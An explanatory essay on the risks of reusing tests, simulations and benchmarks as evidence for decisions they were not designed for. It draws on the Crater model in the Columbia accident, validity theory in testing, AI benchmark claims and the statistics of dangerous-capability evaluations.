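# Tests, Wargames and Simulations Used as Evidence for Decisions They Were Not Built to Inform

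## The gap between what a test was built for and what it is used to decide

Organisations that depend on dangerous or expensive systems can seldom answer a question by trying the real thing. An army cannot fight a war to find out whether its plan works, and a space agency cannot bring a crew home in a damaged ship to learn whether the ship will hold. They rely instead on evaluations, which here means any test, wargame, simulation or study whose result someone offers as evidence about a system, a plan or a force.

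Every evaluation has a design purpose, the question it was built to answer. This often differs from the decision target, the question someone must answer to make a decision on a sound basis. Good tests are slow and expensive to make and decisions have deadlines, so people use results that already exist. To apply such a result to the new question, they need one or more linking assumptions, which are claims about the world that must be true for the result to be relevant to the decision target.

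In a hypothetical case, a haulage firm wants to choose between two makes of brake pad, so it measures how far a loaded lorry travels before it stops on a dry, level track. A year later, a manager cites the result to approve a mountain route in winter. Even if the measurements are exact, the manager is now assuming that the pad that grips better when cold also grips better after twenty minutes of descent, and that stopping distance on ice bears some known relation to stopping distance on dry asphalt. Either assumption might be true, but nobody has tested them, and quite possibly nobody has noticed that the approval depends on them.

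### Five choices that follow from the purpose

A test's purpose shapes the tasks its makers sample, the conditions they impose, how they score, the pass mark they set and the errors they tolerate. The haulage firm sampled single hard stops and left out long descents. It chose a dry track because rain would have made the pads harder to compare, but this also made the test a poor guide to braking on a winter road. It scored the pads by stopping distance and did not record heat.

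The firm based the pass mark on the price of the pads. It would buy the more expensive pad if that pad stopped the lorry five metres sooner, a margin unrelated to the length of road before a hairpin bend. Three runs with each pad seemed enough because choosing the wrong one would cost only money, but wrongly approving the route could kill a driver.

The tolerance for error is the hardest of these choices to recover later. A test record usually lists the tasks and conditions, but seldom which kind of mistake the makers more wanted to avoid. A later user who learns only that the test "errs on the safe side" may not ask which side that was, or for what range of cases anyone had checked this.

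### The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on mission STS-107 on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a breach in its leading edge. Columbia broke up and its crew of seven died.

In the days after the strike a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, the Debris Assessment Team, tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Their main tool was Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss, printed it in full:

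$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\, d\, \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here p is the depth of penetration; L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile; V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface; V* is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating; and S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiment, so the formula is partly a summary of past tests and is reliable only over roughly the conditions those tests covered.

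They did not reach far. Engineers had fired ice and foam at single tiles, with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. They tried nothing bigger because they did not believe that bigger debris could ever hit the shuttle. In normal use analysts ran Crater on launch day, to judge whether small debris, usually ice from the tank, threatened the vehicle. The Board set the validated ranges beside the values for STS-107:

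| Quantity | Validated range | STS-107 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within the limits, but its volume was about 400 times that of the largest test piece, a ratio the team at the time put at 640. Size also affected the formula through the velocity needed to break the coating. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the slides in which Boeing's analysts reported their findings, listed this velocity for four sizes of test projectile. It fell from 542 feet per second for the smallest to 208 for the 3-cubic-inch piece.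 For the foam from the tank, the analysts entered 33, which did not come from any test. When they doubled it, the predicted depth dropped from 3.37 inches to 2.49.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. In one case on the slides, it predicted a 4.7-inch hole in a tile less than 3 inches thick. Taken at face value, this meant that the foam had exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because Crater does not account for the tile's lower layer, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. Crater had also predicted deeper penetration in calibration tests than actually occurred, so engineers classed it as a "conservative" tool. They concluded that the foam had stopped at the dense layer.

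The second reason, that Crater is conservative, is where the reuse went wrong. Crater's tendency to overestimate damage had been established only for small pieces striking single tiles. That tendency suited its design purpose, since on launch day an overestimate would lead at most to needless caution, while an underestimate might lead to the loss of a shuttle. Outside those cases, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it, Crater's precision is unknown. The engineers knew they had taken the formula beyond its tests. Parker and colleagues gave the volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the debris and 3 for the test pieces, on the same slide that argued for Crater's conservatism. But they also assumed, without a test to support it, that the formula would still err in the same direction, and they used that assumption to discount a bad result by an amount that nobody could calculate.

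The team treated the leading edge of the wing in much the same way, and there the consequences were fatal. The edge consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite unlike tile. The team used a separate formula for these panels, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice to help choose the panels' thickness. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that a strike at that angle would not go through, although they had no data on foam striking carbon-carbon. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this step, according to the Board, but nobody ran a further analysis.

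After the accident, NASA fired large blocks of foam at both tiles and carbon-carbon panels. Kerr, in *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System*, reports that five shots at tiles did very little damage, with foam sizes, speeds and angles close to those of the strike. Two more shots hit carbon-carbon panels with blocks of about 1,200 cubic inches. One cracked a panel's rib. The other landed a few centimetres nearer the middle of its panel, hit with most of the block's edge, and made a hole 41 by 42.5 centimetres.

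Crater seems to have overstated the damage to the tiles. Accepting its raw figure would have raised a false alarm about them, though that alarm might still have got the wing photographed. The engineers discounted the figure and were roughly right about the tiles, by luck as much as by judgement, but the same style of reasoning falsely reassured them about the panels.

Parker and colleagues also borrowed criteria from a 1996 study of micrometeoroids and orbital debris to decide how much heat damage the wing's structure could stand. The study's purpose was to assess a risk in orbit that nobody could control, so its criteria allowed temperatures well beyond the design limit and even small holes in the structure. Those criteria are reasonable for unavoidable hazards. On STS-107, they helped to support the conclusion "safe return indicated", subject to one unfinished thermal analysis, when NASA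 could still have looked at the wing.

The Board found that on 17 January, before any analysis began, managers had already shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue, and that by 22 January they had declined to seek pictures. The analysis gave that belief official support, so the model contributed to the decision but was not its only cause. By 29 January, when the Defense Department offered imagery, the managers' meeting had concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. A senior NASA official therefore accepted the offer only on condition that it did not interfere with other work, and NASA obtained no pictures.

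It was reasonable for the engineers to run Crater. They had a week, and more general impact codes needed time for checking against tests before anyone could rely on them. Crater's output could have justified finding out more, and the team did ask for images of the wing, but the output could not serve as an upper limit on the damage.

### Reuse that holds up

Crater was itself adapted from a 1966 equation from the Apollo programme for predicting the pits that micrometeoroids make in a spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers modified it for the shuttle's tiles and compared its predictions with the results of tests that dropped ice and fired sprayed-on foam. It then worked as intended for small debris.

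Going from a speck of rock in space to a lump of ice on a launch pad was a bigger step than going from a small piece of foam to a large one, as in 2003. But the engineers who took the bigger step had stated their assumption that one law of cratering could cover both cases after adjustment, and they had tested it in the range where they meant to use it. The 2003 assumption was that a formula that overpredicts for 3 cubic inches would also overpredict for 1,200, and the first shots that could have tested it came after the accident.

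### Failures of other kinds

Four other things can go wrong with a test, and the remedies differ. A badly made test gives wrong answers even to the question it was built for. If the people who calibrated Crater had misread their instruments, the formula would have given wrong results for small ice as well, and using it only for small ice would not have helped. A test may also stop measuring the ability it was built to measure because its subject has trained on it, as when a class has seen the examination paper or the questions turn up in an AI model's training data. Someone may falsify a result. Or someone may cite a sound, accurately recorded test for a finding it does not contain, which a reader can catch by checking the original record.

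A reused test result can pass all of these checks and still fail to support the decision. The test can be well made, the subject unprepared, the record honest and the quotation exact. An auditor who examines only the test will miss the fault, because it lies in the assumption that links the result to the decision. To find it, the auditor has to know what the decision was.

Real cases combine more than one kind of gap. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before. Don McCormack, the manager who briefed Columbia's mission managers on 24 January, called Crater the "official evaluation tool" when he summarised the findings. He mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, point of impact and angle, all inputs to the formula. He did not mention that nobody had tested the formula on anything near that size, so the managers heard a more certain result than the analysts had written down.

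### Military planning and AI deployment

Military planning and AI development rely more than most fields on results from tests built for other purposes, because a direct trial is either impossible or reckless. Military staffs run field trials and computer simulations, as well as wargames, in which players make decisions in a model of a conflict without real forces. A staff may hold a wargame to look for weak points in a plan, and somebody may later cite its outcome as a forecast or as a reason to buy a weapon. Companies that develop AI models test them on fixed sets of tasks, mainly to compare one model with another, and the scores then reach people who must decide whether a model is fit for a hospital or safe to release.

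California has required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over or automated control otherwise ends. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these reports are useful as records of testing but fail as a ranking of companies by safety, since each company picks its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy. Federal crash reports count incidents without the miles driven, so a larger fleet will tend to look worse.

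Operating records can support a comparison if someone supplies the missing baseline. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis by Kusano and colleagues, which compared crashes over 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with passengers and no human driver with benchmarks constructed for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than raw crash counts. The comparison still depends on the two groups having driven in similar places and conditions, and on mileage data that the operator is best placed to provide but has an interest in.

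## Whether validity belongs to a test or to its use

Most specialists in educational and psychological testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a test's results. They therefore object when people call a test itself valid or invalid, as people often do. If they are right, someone who uses a sound test for a new decision cannot assume that it is valid for that decision.

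This view took decades to form. In the 1920s psychologists asked whether a test measured what it was supposed to measure. Later many of them asked how closely its scores correlated with an outcome that mattered, such as college marks. But the same scores can suit one purpose better than another. An entrance examination may predict college marks well and still be a poor measure of intelligence, since marks also depend on how teachers grade. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl concluded that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test, not the test itself.

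Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the view its best-known form in 1989. His restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it. He used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including the behaviour of groups and objects and performance in realistic simulations, so his account covers much more than school examinations.

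A test is meant to measure a construct, a quality such as reading ability that cannot be observed directly. Messick named two main threats to validity. The test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something else. For example, long, wordy questions in a mathematics test make poor readers look worse at mathematics than they are, and a well-known tune in a sight-reading test makes some musicians look better at sight-reading than they are. Whether such a feature is a flaw depends on how the test is used. Messick points out that a heavy reading load can help a test predict who will do well in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge.

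The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose latest English edition dates from 2014. It calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. It requires test developers to state the uses they intend and warn against likely misuses, and it requires users to justify any interpretation of scores that nobody has validated, with new evidence if necessary. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not justify using the test to judge teachers.

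### From a driving test to an ambulance

Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out a procedure for applying this view. The evaluator writes down the claims that lead from a performance to a decision, then judges how plausible each one is. Kane discusses four kinds of inference in this chain: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose an ambulance service is short of drivers and decides to hire anyone who has passed the ordinary driving test.

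The new use does not weaken the scoring or generalization inferences. Scoring is the step from what the candidate did to a mark. The examiner must notice her faults and weigh them as another examiner would, which the licensing authority can check by having two examiners mark the same drive. Generalization is the step from that mark to how she would do on other routes and on other days, and retests would show whether it holds.

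Extrapolation is the inference from test drives to real driving. The licensing authority needs to know that people who pass will drive safely in ordinary traffic, and it can check this against the crash records of new drivers. The ambulance service has to extrapolate much further, to a heavy vehicle at speed, perhaps at night, with a patient in the back whom hard braking could injure. The chain of inference fails at this step because the test included none of these conditions. It even required candidates to stop at every red light, whereas an ambulance driver must sometimes judge when it is safe to go through one.

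The decision link is weak too. The authority set its pass mark to keep dangerous beginners off the road, not to choose among competent drivers. Every applicant the service would consider has passed, so it cannot use a pass to choose among them. The service also assumes that selecting better drivers works better than the alternatives, such as training the people it recruits. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a school district that turns away children who score low on a kindergarten readiness test. The scores may correctly predict who will struggle, yet those children might still gain the most from attending. Similarly, if the service trains its recruits and the weaker drivers catch up, it gains little by selecting on driving.

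More evidence for the first two links would not strengthen the others. Even if examiners agreed perfectly, the service would not know how applicants drive in emergencies. It could instead ask experienced crews which driving tasks come up most often and matter most, and test applicants on a sample of those tasks in an ambulance. Or it could follow its recruits and compare the faults recorded in their licence tests with how they later drive on emergency calls. To set a hiring standard, it would need to know what level of performance goes with each number of faults, and a correlation alone does not show that. Serious crashes are rare, so the service might have to rely on instructors' ratings, which it would also need to check. And since all its recruits passed the licence test, their fault counts may be too similar to show a relationship even if one exists.

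The service would need much less evidence to use the ordinary test only for rejecting applicants. If it refused anyone who had failed the test and not yet passed it, it would be assuming only that someone who cannot drive a car safely in normal traffic is not ready to drive an ambulance to an emergency. Few people would ask for a study before accepting that, so the test can justify rejecting an applicant even though it cannot justify hiring one.

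Kane's procedure works only if the evaluator thinks of the right assumptions. In 1992 he illustrated it with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and listed seven assumptions behind its use. Messick noticed that none of the seven concerned how the test added up its marks. A single total lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, even if calculus needs both. A driving test that only counts faults has the same defect, since someone who observes badly at junctions may pass by driving well elsewhere. Messick proposed six aspects of validity as a check against such omissions: the content of the tasks, the mental processes they require, the structure of the scoring, how far results generalize, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using them. The list makes an oversight less likely, but an evaluator can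 still judge any of the six aspects poorly.

### Accuracy and adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker reached a similar position by studying climate models. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argued that when a model's output fits the observed climate, the fit might confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself. A model that reproduces the past century's average temperatures may be adequate for estimating future averages but inadequate for predicting rainfall in one valley.

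A model is accurate to the extent that it matches what it represents. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker argued that a model's adequacy also depends on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. An inaccurate model can therefore be adequate. An underground railway map distorts distances and directions, but passengers can still use it to work out where to change trains. NASA's Crater formula overestimated damage, but this did little harm when engineers used it to screen for small debris on launch day.

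A more accurate model can also be inadequate if it isn't ready in time for the decision. A general impact code that took a month to check would not have helped the engineers during Columbia's flight.

An evaluator can check a model's accuracy by comparing its output with observations, where these exist. To judge whether the model is adequate for a purpose, as Parker proposes, the evaluator must also work out which errors would matter for that purpose and how large they could be before the decision changed. Often nobody can check adequacy directly, because the purpose is to learn about something that has not happened yet. Accuracy can then serve as evidence of adequacy, provided the evaluator can explain why success in the observed cases should carry over to the one in question. Military organisations apply a similar principle in accreditation, an official finding that a model or simulation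 is acceptable for one specified use.

### Borsboom's dissent

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the prevailing view and argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. By this definition, a mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. It is equally valid in a hospital and a brewery, because its validity doesn't depend on what people do with the reading.

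Their definition draws attention to a possibility that the prevailing view can obscure, which is that a score may predict an outcome without measuring anything that helps to produce it. Suppose that recruits who passed their driving test first time make better ambulance drivers, but only because most of them grew up on farms and drove heavy vehicles young. The service could rely on this correlation for years and then lose it when it began recruiting in a city. It would have better reason to expect the correlation to hold for new recruits if it knew which attribute caused the scores and that ambulance driving depended on the same attribute. Borsboom's question is therefore worth asking when someone extrapolates from test scores.

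But the answer does not settle whether to use a test for a particular decision. Suppose the driving test measures skill in ordinary traffic, in the causal sense that Borsboom and his co-authors require. They would call it a valid measure of that skill, but could still think it a mistake to hire ambulance drivers based on it. Kane would say that this use of the test lacks support. Both sides would tell the ambulance service to look for the same missing evidence about emergency driving, so to that extent their disagreement is about the word "validity".

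The choice of word can still affect what people do. When a NASA manager called Crater the "official evaluation tool", he gave his listeners no particular reason to ask about its use. People who think of validity as a property of a tool are likely to assume that the tool remains valid when it is put to a new use.

Gregory Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, takes a middle position. He argues that specialists have used "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it, and that these need different methods. His distinction helps when someone audits a reused result, because the people who made the test can usually explain what its scores mean but may never have heard of the decision. But the broader definition has a practical advantage, because an auditor who adopts it cannot declare a result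 valid after checking only what it measures.

Some measurement specialists also complain that Messick overloaded the concept of validity by including the social consequences of testing, but he counted a harmful consequence against validity only when it arose from a fault in the test, such as an irrelevant source of difficulty. An ambulance service's written test has such a fault if applicants fail because its vocabulary is harder than the job requires. If they fail because they lack a skill the job requires, the service may still have a problem, but with its policy rather than its test.

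### Whether the maker's intention matters

Another objection is that evidence can be good even if it was not produced for the purpose it now serves. Climatologists learn from tree rings and archaeologists from rubbish heaps, though neither was made to inform them. There seems to be no reason why a test result should lose its force just because someone produced it for another purpose.

The objection is right that a designer's intention does not by itself change what a test result is evidence of. Two driving tests could have the same routes, examiners, scoring rules and pass marks, even if one was designed to license motorists and the other to select ambulance crews. The same drive would receive the same mark in both, and that mark would be equally good evidence of how the candidate will drive an ambulance.

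A test's original purpose matters because it shaped the makers' choices. People designing a driving test would not normally ask a candidate to drive through a red light, so the results contain no information about how well anyone does it. Crater's size limit also followed from its purpose. A user who knows what the formula was for has a good idea of where to look for that limit, which is not apparent from the formula alone. The original purpose is therefore a guide to what a test probably left out, especially when its records are incomplete.

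The choices that matter include what the subjects knew and how much they had at stake. AERA, APA and NCME list motivation and preparation among the conditions that can affect performance and that researchers should report. Both may change as soon as a test acquires a new use. If the ambulance service announced that it would hire the applicants with the fewest faults, people would start to practise for a perfect test drive. Fault counts from before the announcement would keep whatever meaning they had, but later ones might reflect coaching, even though the maker's intention had not changed.

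### How much new evidence a new use requires

If every use of a test needs its own validation, the theory might seem to forbid all reuse. Nobody has time to build a new test for each decision, so under such a ban decision-makers would either ignore relevant results or keep using them without asking whether they apply.

The Standards require a user to give a rationale for a new interpretation and to collect new evidence where necessary. How much is necessary depends on the existing evidence and on what people have learned from similar uses. In some cases an organisation need not run its own study.

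Employment testing is the clearest case. The correlation between a test and performance in a particular job varies a good deal between workplaces, and psychologists once concluded that every employer had to run its own study. When researchers pooled the studies, they found that in some fields much of the variation was due to small samples, narrow ranges of scores and unreliable measures of performance. An employer whose workplace resembles those in a large and consistent body of studies may learn more from the pooled result than from testing thirty of its own staff, which could even mislead it. Local evidence becomes more valuable if the job or the applicants differ markedly from those in the earlier studies.

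So the theory permits reuse but does not specify how much evidence is enough. That is a matter of professional judgement, with more evidence expected when the stakes are higher. A manager under pressure can abuse this freedom by writing a plausible rationale for a decision already taken. Honest users can also misread scores. O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin, in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, point to evidence that test users have difficulty understanding scores, and they treat the interpretations users actually make as part of validity. Even excellent support for the intended reading of a score does not help if the person taking the decision reads it differently.

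### Matching claims to evidence in AI

AI developers especially need rules about reuse, because the people who test a model often aren't the ones who decide what to do with it. Yet *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that carry out tasks, notes that evaluators have paid little attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim that someone wants to make. They ask whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. They also ask whether the evaluators measured the same thing that the claim is about, and if not, what connects the two. The answers determine which of five kinds of validity need the most attention:

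- **Content validity:** whether the tasks cover the relevant ground.
- **External validity:** whether the result holds in other settings.
- **Criterion validity:** whether scores predict the outcome of interest or agree with an established standard.
- **Construct validity:** whether scores reflect the abstract quality in question and not some other quality.
- **Consequential validity:** whether using the result has the effects it should.

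Their main case study is GPQA, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, although they had unrestricted access to the web and spent over half an hour on each question. An early system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent, and models have improved quickly since.

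Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

| Claim about AI models | Evidence that GPQA offers | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| They can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts | A check that the questions cover each subject evenly; comparison with other multiple-choice science tests |
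| They can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | The same, with experts' accuracy as an outside standard | Questions from fields such as medicine and engineering; open-ended questions; proof that scores predict results in, say, graduate examinations |
| They have general reasoning abilities | The questions call for some problem-solving in several subjects | Evidence that separates reasoning from memory; agreement with dedicated tests of reasoning; tasks from outside science |

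The claim about multiple-choice questions concerns what GPQA measures, so the main issues are content and external validity. The claim about specialised sciences concerns something that evaluators could measure but have not, so it mainly needs criterion validity. A strong enough study of prediction might make it unnecessary to settle what "scientific competence" is. Here Salaudeen and colleagues depart from Messick, who treated every kind of evidence as part of construct validity. They also set aside Borsboom's definition of validity because it leaves out the use of results in decisions.

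The claim about reasoning needs all five kinds of support. Evaluators would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning and do not merely reflect knowledge of science. Inferring that a high-scoring model could diagnose patients would require a further argument connecting scientific reasoning with medical reasoning. Psychologists sometimes have a tested account of how such abilities relate to each other and to the tasks that reveal them, but Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers mostly lack one.

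Part of their case for GPQA has weakened over time. They count the gap between AI models and human experts as a strength, partly because it discouraged people from claiming that models had matched scientists. But the gap shrank as models improved, even though the questions stayed the same, so it gave less protection against exaggerated claims just when people had the most reason to make them. An evaluation's support for a claim can therefore need to be reassessed even when nobody has changed the test.

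The framework allows a good deal of reuse. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim. They also note that methods that improve performance across several benchmarks tend to do better on new tasks. A benchmark can therefore guide research without certifying a particular model for a particular job. But the framework cannot set a point at which the evidence becomes sufficient. Salaudeen and colleagues say its ratings of each claim are subjective, and two careful reviewers could disagree about them.

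Even a well-supported claim does not settle a decision. The decision is the last link in Kane's chain, and it also depends on how much harm an error would do. Salaudeen and colleagues advise organisations to set in advance how much risk they will accept, and to demand stronger evidence where an error would do more harm. The same evidence for a claim about reasoning might be good enough for choosing a model to solve puzzles in a game, but would be too weak for choosing one to sort emergency patients.

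Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reduces the method to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It recommends that policymakers ask these questions about statements such as Anthropic's description of its Claude models as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities."

Benchmark developers can make such checks easier by stating what their results do not support. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents an 18-item benchmark that tests whether models can tell an instruction from, for example, a quotation of one. Reynolds offers it for diagnosing faults in test items, scoring and named models under controlled conditions. He excludes certifying a model for deployment and ranking vendors, and says that each would be a new use requiring its own evidence.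 Anyone who cites his results for either purpose does so without his support and would have to supply that evidence.

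## How much a result can say about a different question

Even a relevant result may be too weak to justify a decision. A reader can use a few numerical estimates to calculate how weak it is and how much of its strength remains when the question changes.

### Bayes' rule and a test for danger

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new AI model is dangerous, meaning that it could guide a novice through making a toxin. The developer gives it a rule-out test, which is easy enough that failing it is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Passing is the unwelcome result, because it means the model managed the tasks. Suppose also that 95 per cent of dangerous models would pass, as would 50 per cent of harmless ones, because a model can know a lot of chemistry without being able to guide a novice through making a toxin.

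Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Of the dangerous models, 95 would pass and 5 would fail. Of the harmless ones, 450 would pass and 450 would fail. So 5 of the 455 models that fail would be dangerous (about 1.1 per cent), compared with 95 of the 545 that pass (about 17 per cent).

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one line. With D for dangerous, H for harmless and r for the result, it reads:

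$$\frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(H \mid r)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is harmless. The developer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 5/50, or 0.1, which changes the odds to 1 to 90. A pass has a ratio of 95/50, or 1.9, which changes them to 1.9 to 9. Someone who cited a pass as proof of danger would therefore be wrong more than four times out of five.

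The likelihood ratio depends as much on how often harmless models pass as on how often dangerous ones do. If harmless models improve until 80 per cent of them pass, a fail lowers the probability of danger only from 10 to 2.7 per cent. If 95 per cent pass, both likelihood ratios equal 1 and the probability stays at 10 per cent whatever the result. This is one effect of saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes several real tests as close to that point.

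A fail is also weaker evidence of safety if elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's full ability) is poor. Suppose weak prompting means that only 70 per cent of dangerous models pass the original test. A fail then lowers the probability of danger to 6.3 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a manager cites the same fail as evidence that the model cannot help anyone break into computer networks. Capable models tend to be good at several things, so perhaps 60 per cent of models with that ability would pass the chemistry test, compared with 55 per cent of models without it. If the probability that the model has the ability is again 10 per cent before the test, the fail lowers it only to 9 per cent, so it is very weak evidence on this question.

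### How low the probability must be

To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs to know what each mistake would cost. Let B be the benefit of releasing a harmless model, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If holding the model back counts as zero, releasing it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. That is positive only if

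$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If L is 19 times B, the bar is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The 1.1 per cent left after a fail is below that, and release has an average value of 0.78B. If L is 1,000 times B, the bar is about 0.1 per cent. The 1.1 per cent is now about eleven times the bar, and release has an average value of minus 10B.

The developer could not have released the model without testing it in either case, because 10 per cent is above both bars. To get under the lower bar with one result, the developer would need a likelihood ratio of 0.009 or less. If half of harmless models still failed the test, no more than 0.45 per cent of dangerous ones could fail it, compared with 5 per cent in the example.

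Several tests together might clear the bar even though one cannot. Two independent fails, each with a ratio of 0.1, would bring the odds to 1 in 900, just short of the bar, and a third would clear it easily. But if a dangerous model failed the first test because the developer prompted it badly, it would probably fail the others for the same reason, and each extra result would lower the odds by much less than a factor of 10.

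Even a strong result can have no bearing on a decision. If L were only four times B, the bar would be 20 per cent, and the developer should release the model whether it passes (17 per cent) or fails, so the developer would have no reason to run the test for that decision.

The rule simplifies the decision to two options, although a developer could also release a model to a few vetted users, with a smaller benefit and a smaller loss. Estimates of L for a catastrophe may also differ by a factor of a hundred. But a developer who cites a test as grounds for release has implicitly judged that the remaining probability is below some threshold, and people who disagree can ask what that threshold was.

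### Twenty failures in a row

Testers often report a count instead of a pass or a fail, for example that a model tried something twenty times and never succeeded. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

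For 20 trials the bound is 13.9 per cent. A model that succeeds about one time in seven would still fail every trial in 5 per cent of such tests. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a success. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

Very small samples can mislead badly. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model seemed unable to solve some classes of problem in a small specialised language, because it failed all three to five attempts at each. When the experimenters tested the same classes on a much larger scale, the model solved between 5 and 38 per cent of the problems. The early failures did not rule out such rates, since the formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent after three failures and 45 per cent after five.

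The bound applies to the success rate per attempt, but a decision-maker may care about the chance that an attacker ever succeeds. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts at a task with a 1 per cent success rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that matters depends partly on whether the attacker can tell a success from a failure, which is easy for a stolen password and hard for a chemical recipe.

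The bound is also not the probability that the model is dangerous, so it can't be compared directly with the bar for release. Calculating that probability requires a prior and an alternative hypothesis. Suppose a model fails all 299 trials, and the prior probability that its true success rate is 1 per cent was 10 per cent. If the alternative is that it never succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the alternative is that it succeeds half as often, the ratio is 0.22 and the probability falls to 2.4 per cent. The same record is therefore much better evidence on whether the model has the ability at all than on whether a safety measure has halved its success rate.

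Above all, the bound holds only for the kind of task the testers sampled. Applying it to real use requires a further step, which Kane calls extrapolation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model might do much better on real tasks than on a standard set of questions.

The error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that one test task in a thousand involves reading a photograph of laboratory equipment, that half of the requests in real use do, and that the model succeeds at all the photograph tasks and fails at everything else. A test of 299 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of including no photographs. The model would then fail every task, and the testers would correctly report that the success rate on tasks like theirs is below 1 per cent, while in real use it was 50 per cent. More trials of the same kind would eventually include a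 photograph, unless the set from which the tasks were drawn contained none.

### Concluding that an ability is absent

Testers can easily show that a model is able to do something, because one success is enough. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats showing that a model lacks an ability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers choose a threshold rate, assume that the model succeeds at least that often, and reject the assumption only if it would make the observed number of successes very improbable. If they have too little data, they therefore continue to presume that the model has the ability.

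The statistical tests are exact for any number of trials and allow for some successes. With a threshold of 1 per cent and the usual 5 per cent tolerance for error, 299 trials are enough if none succeeds, and 473 if one does.

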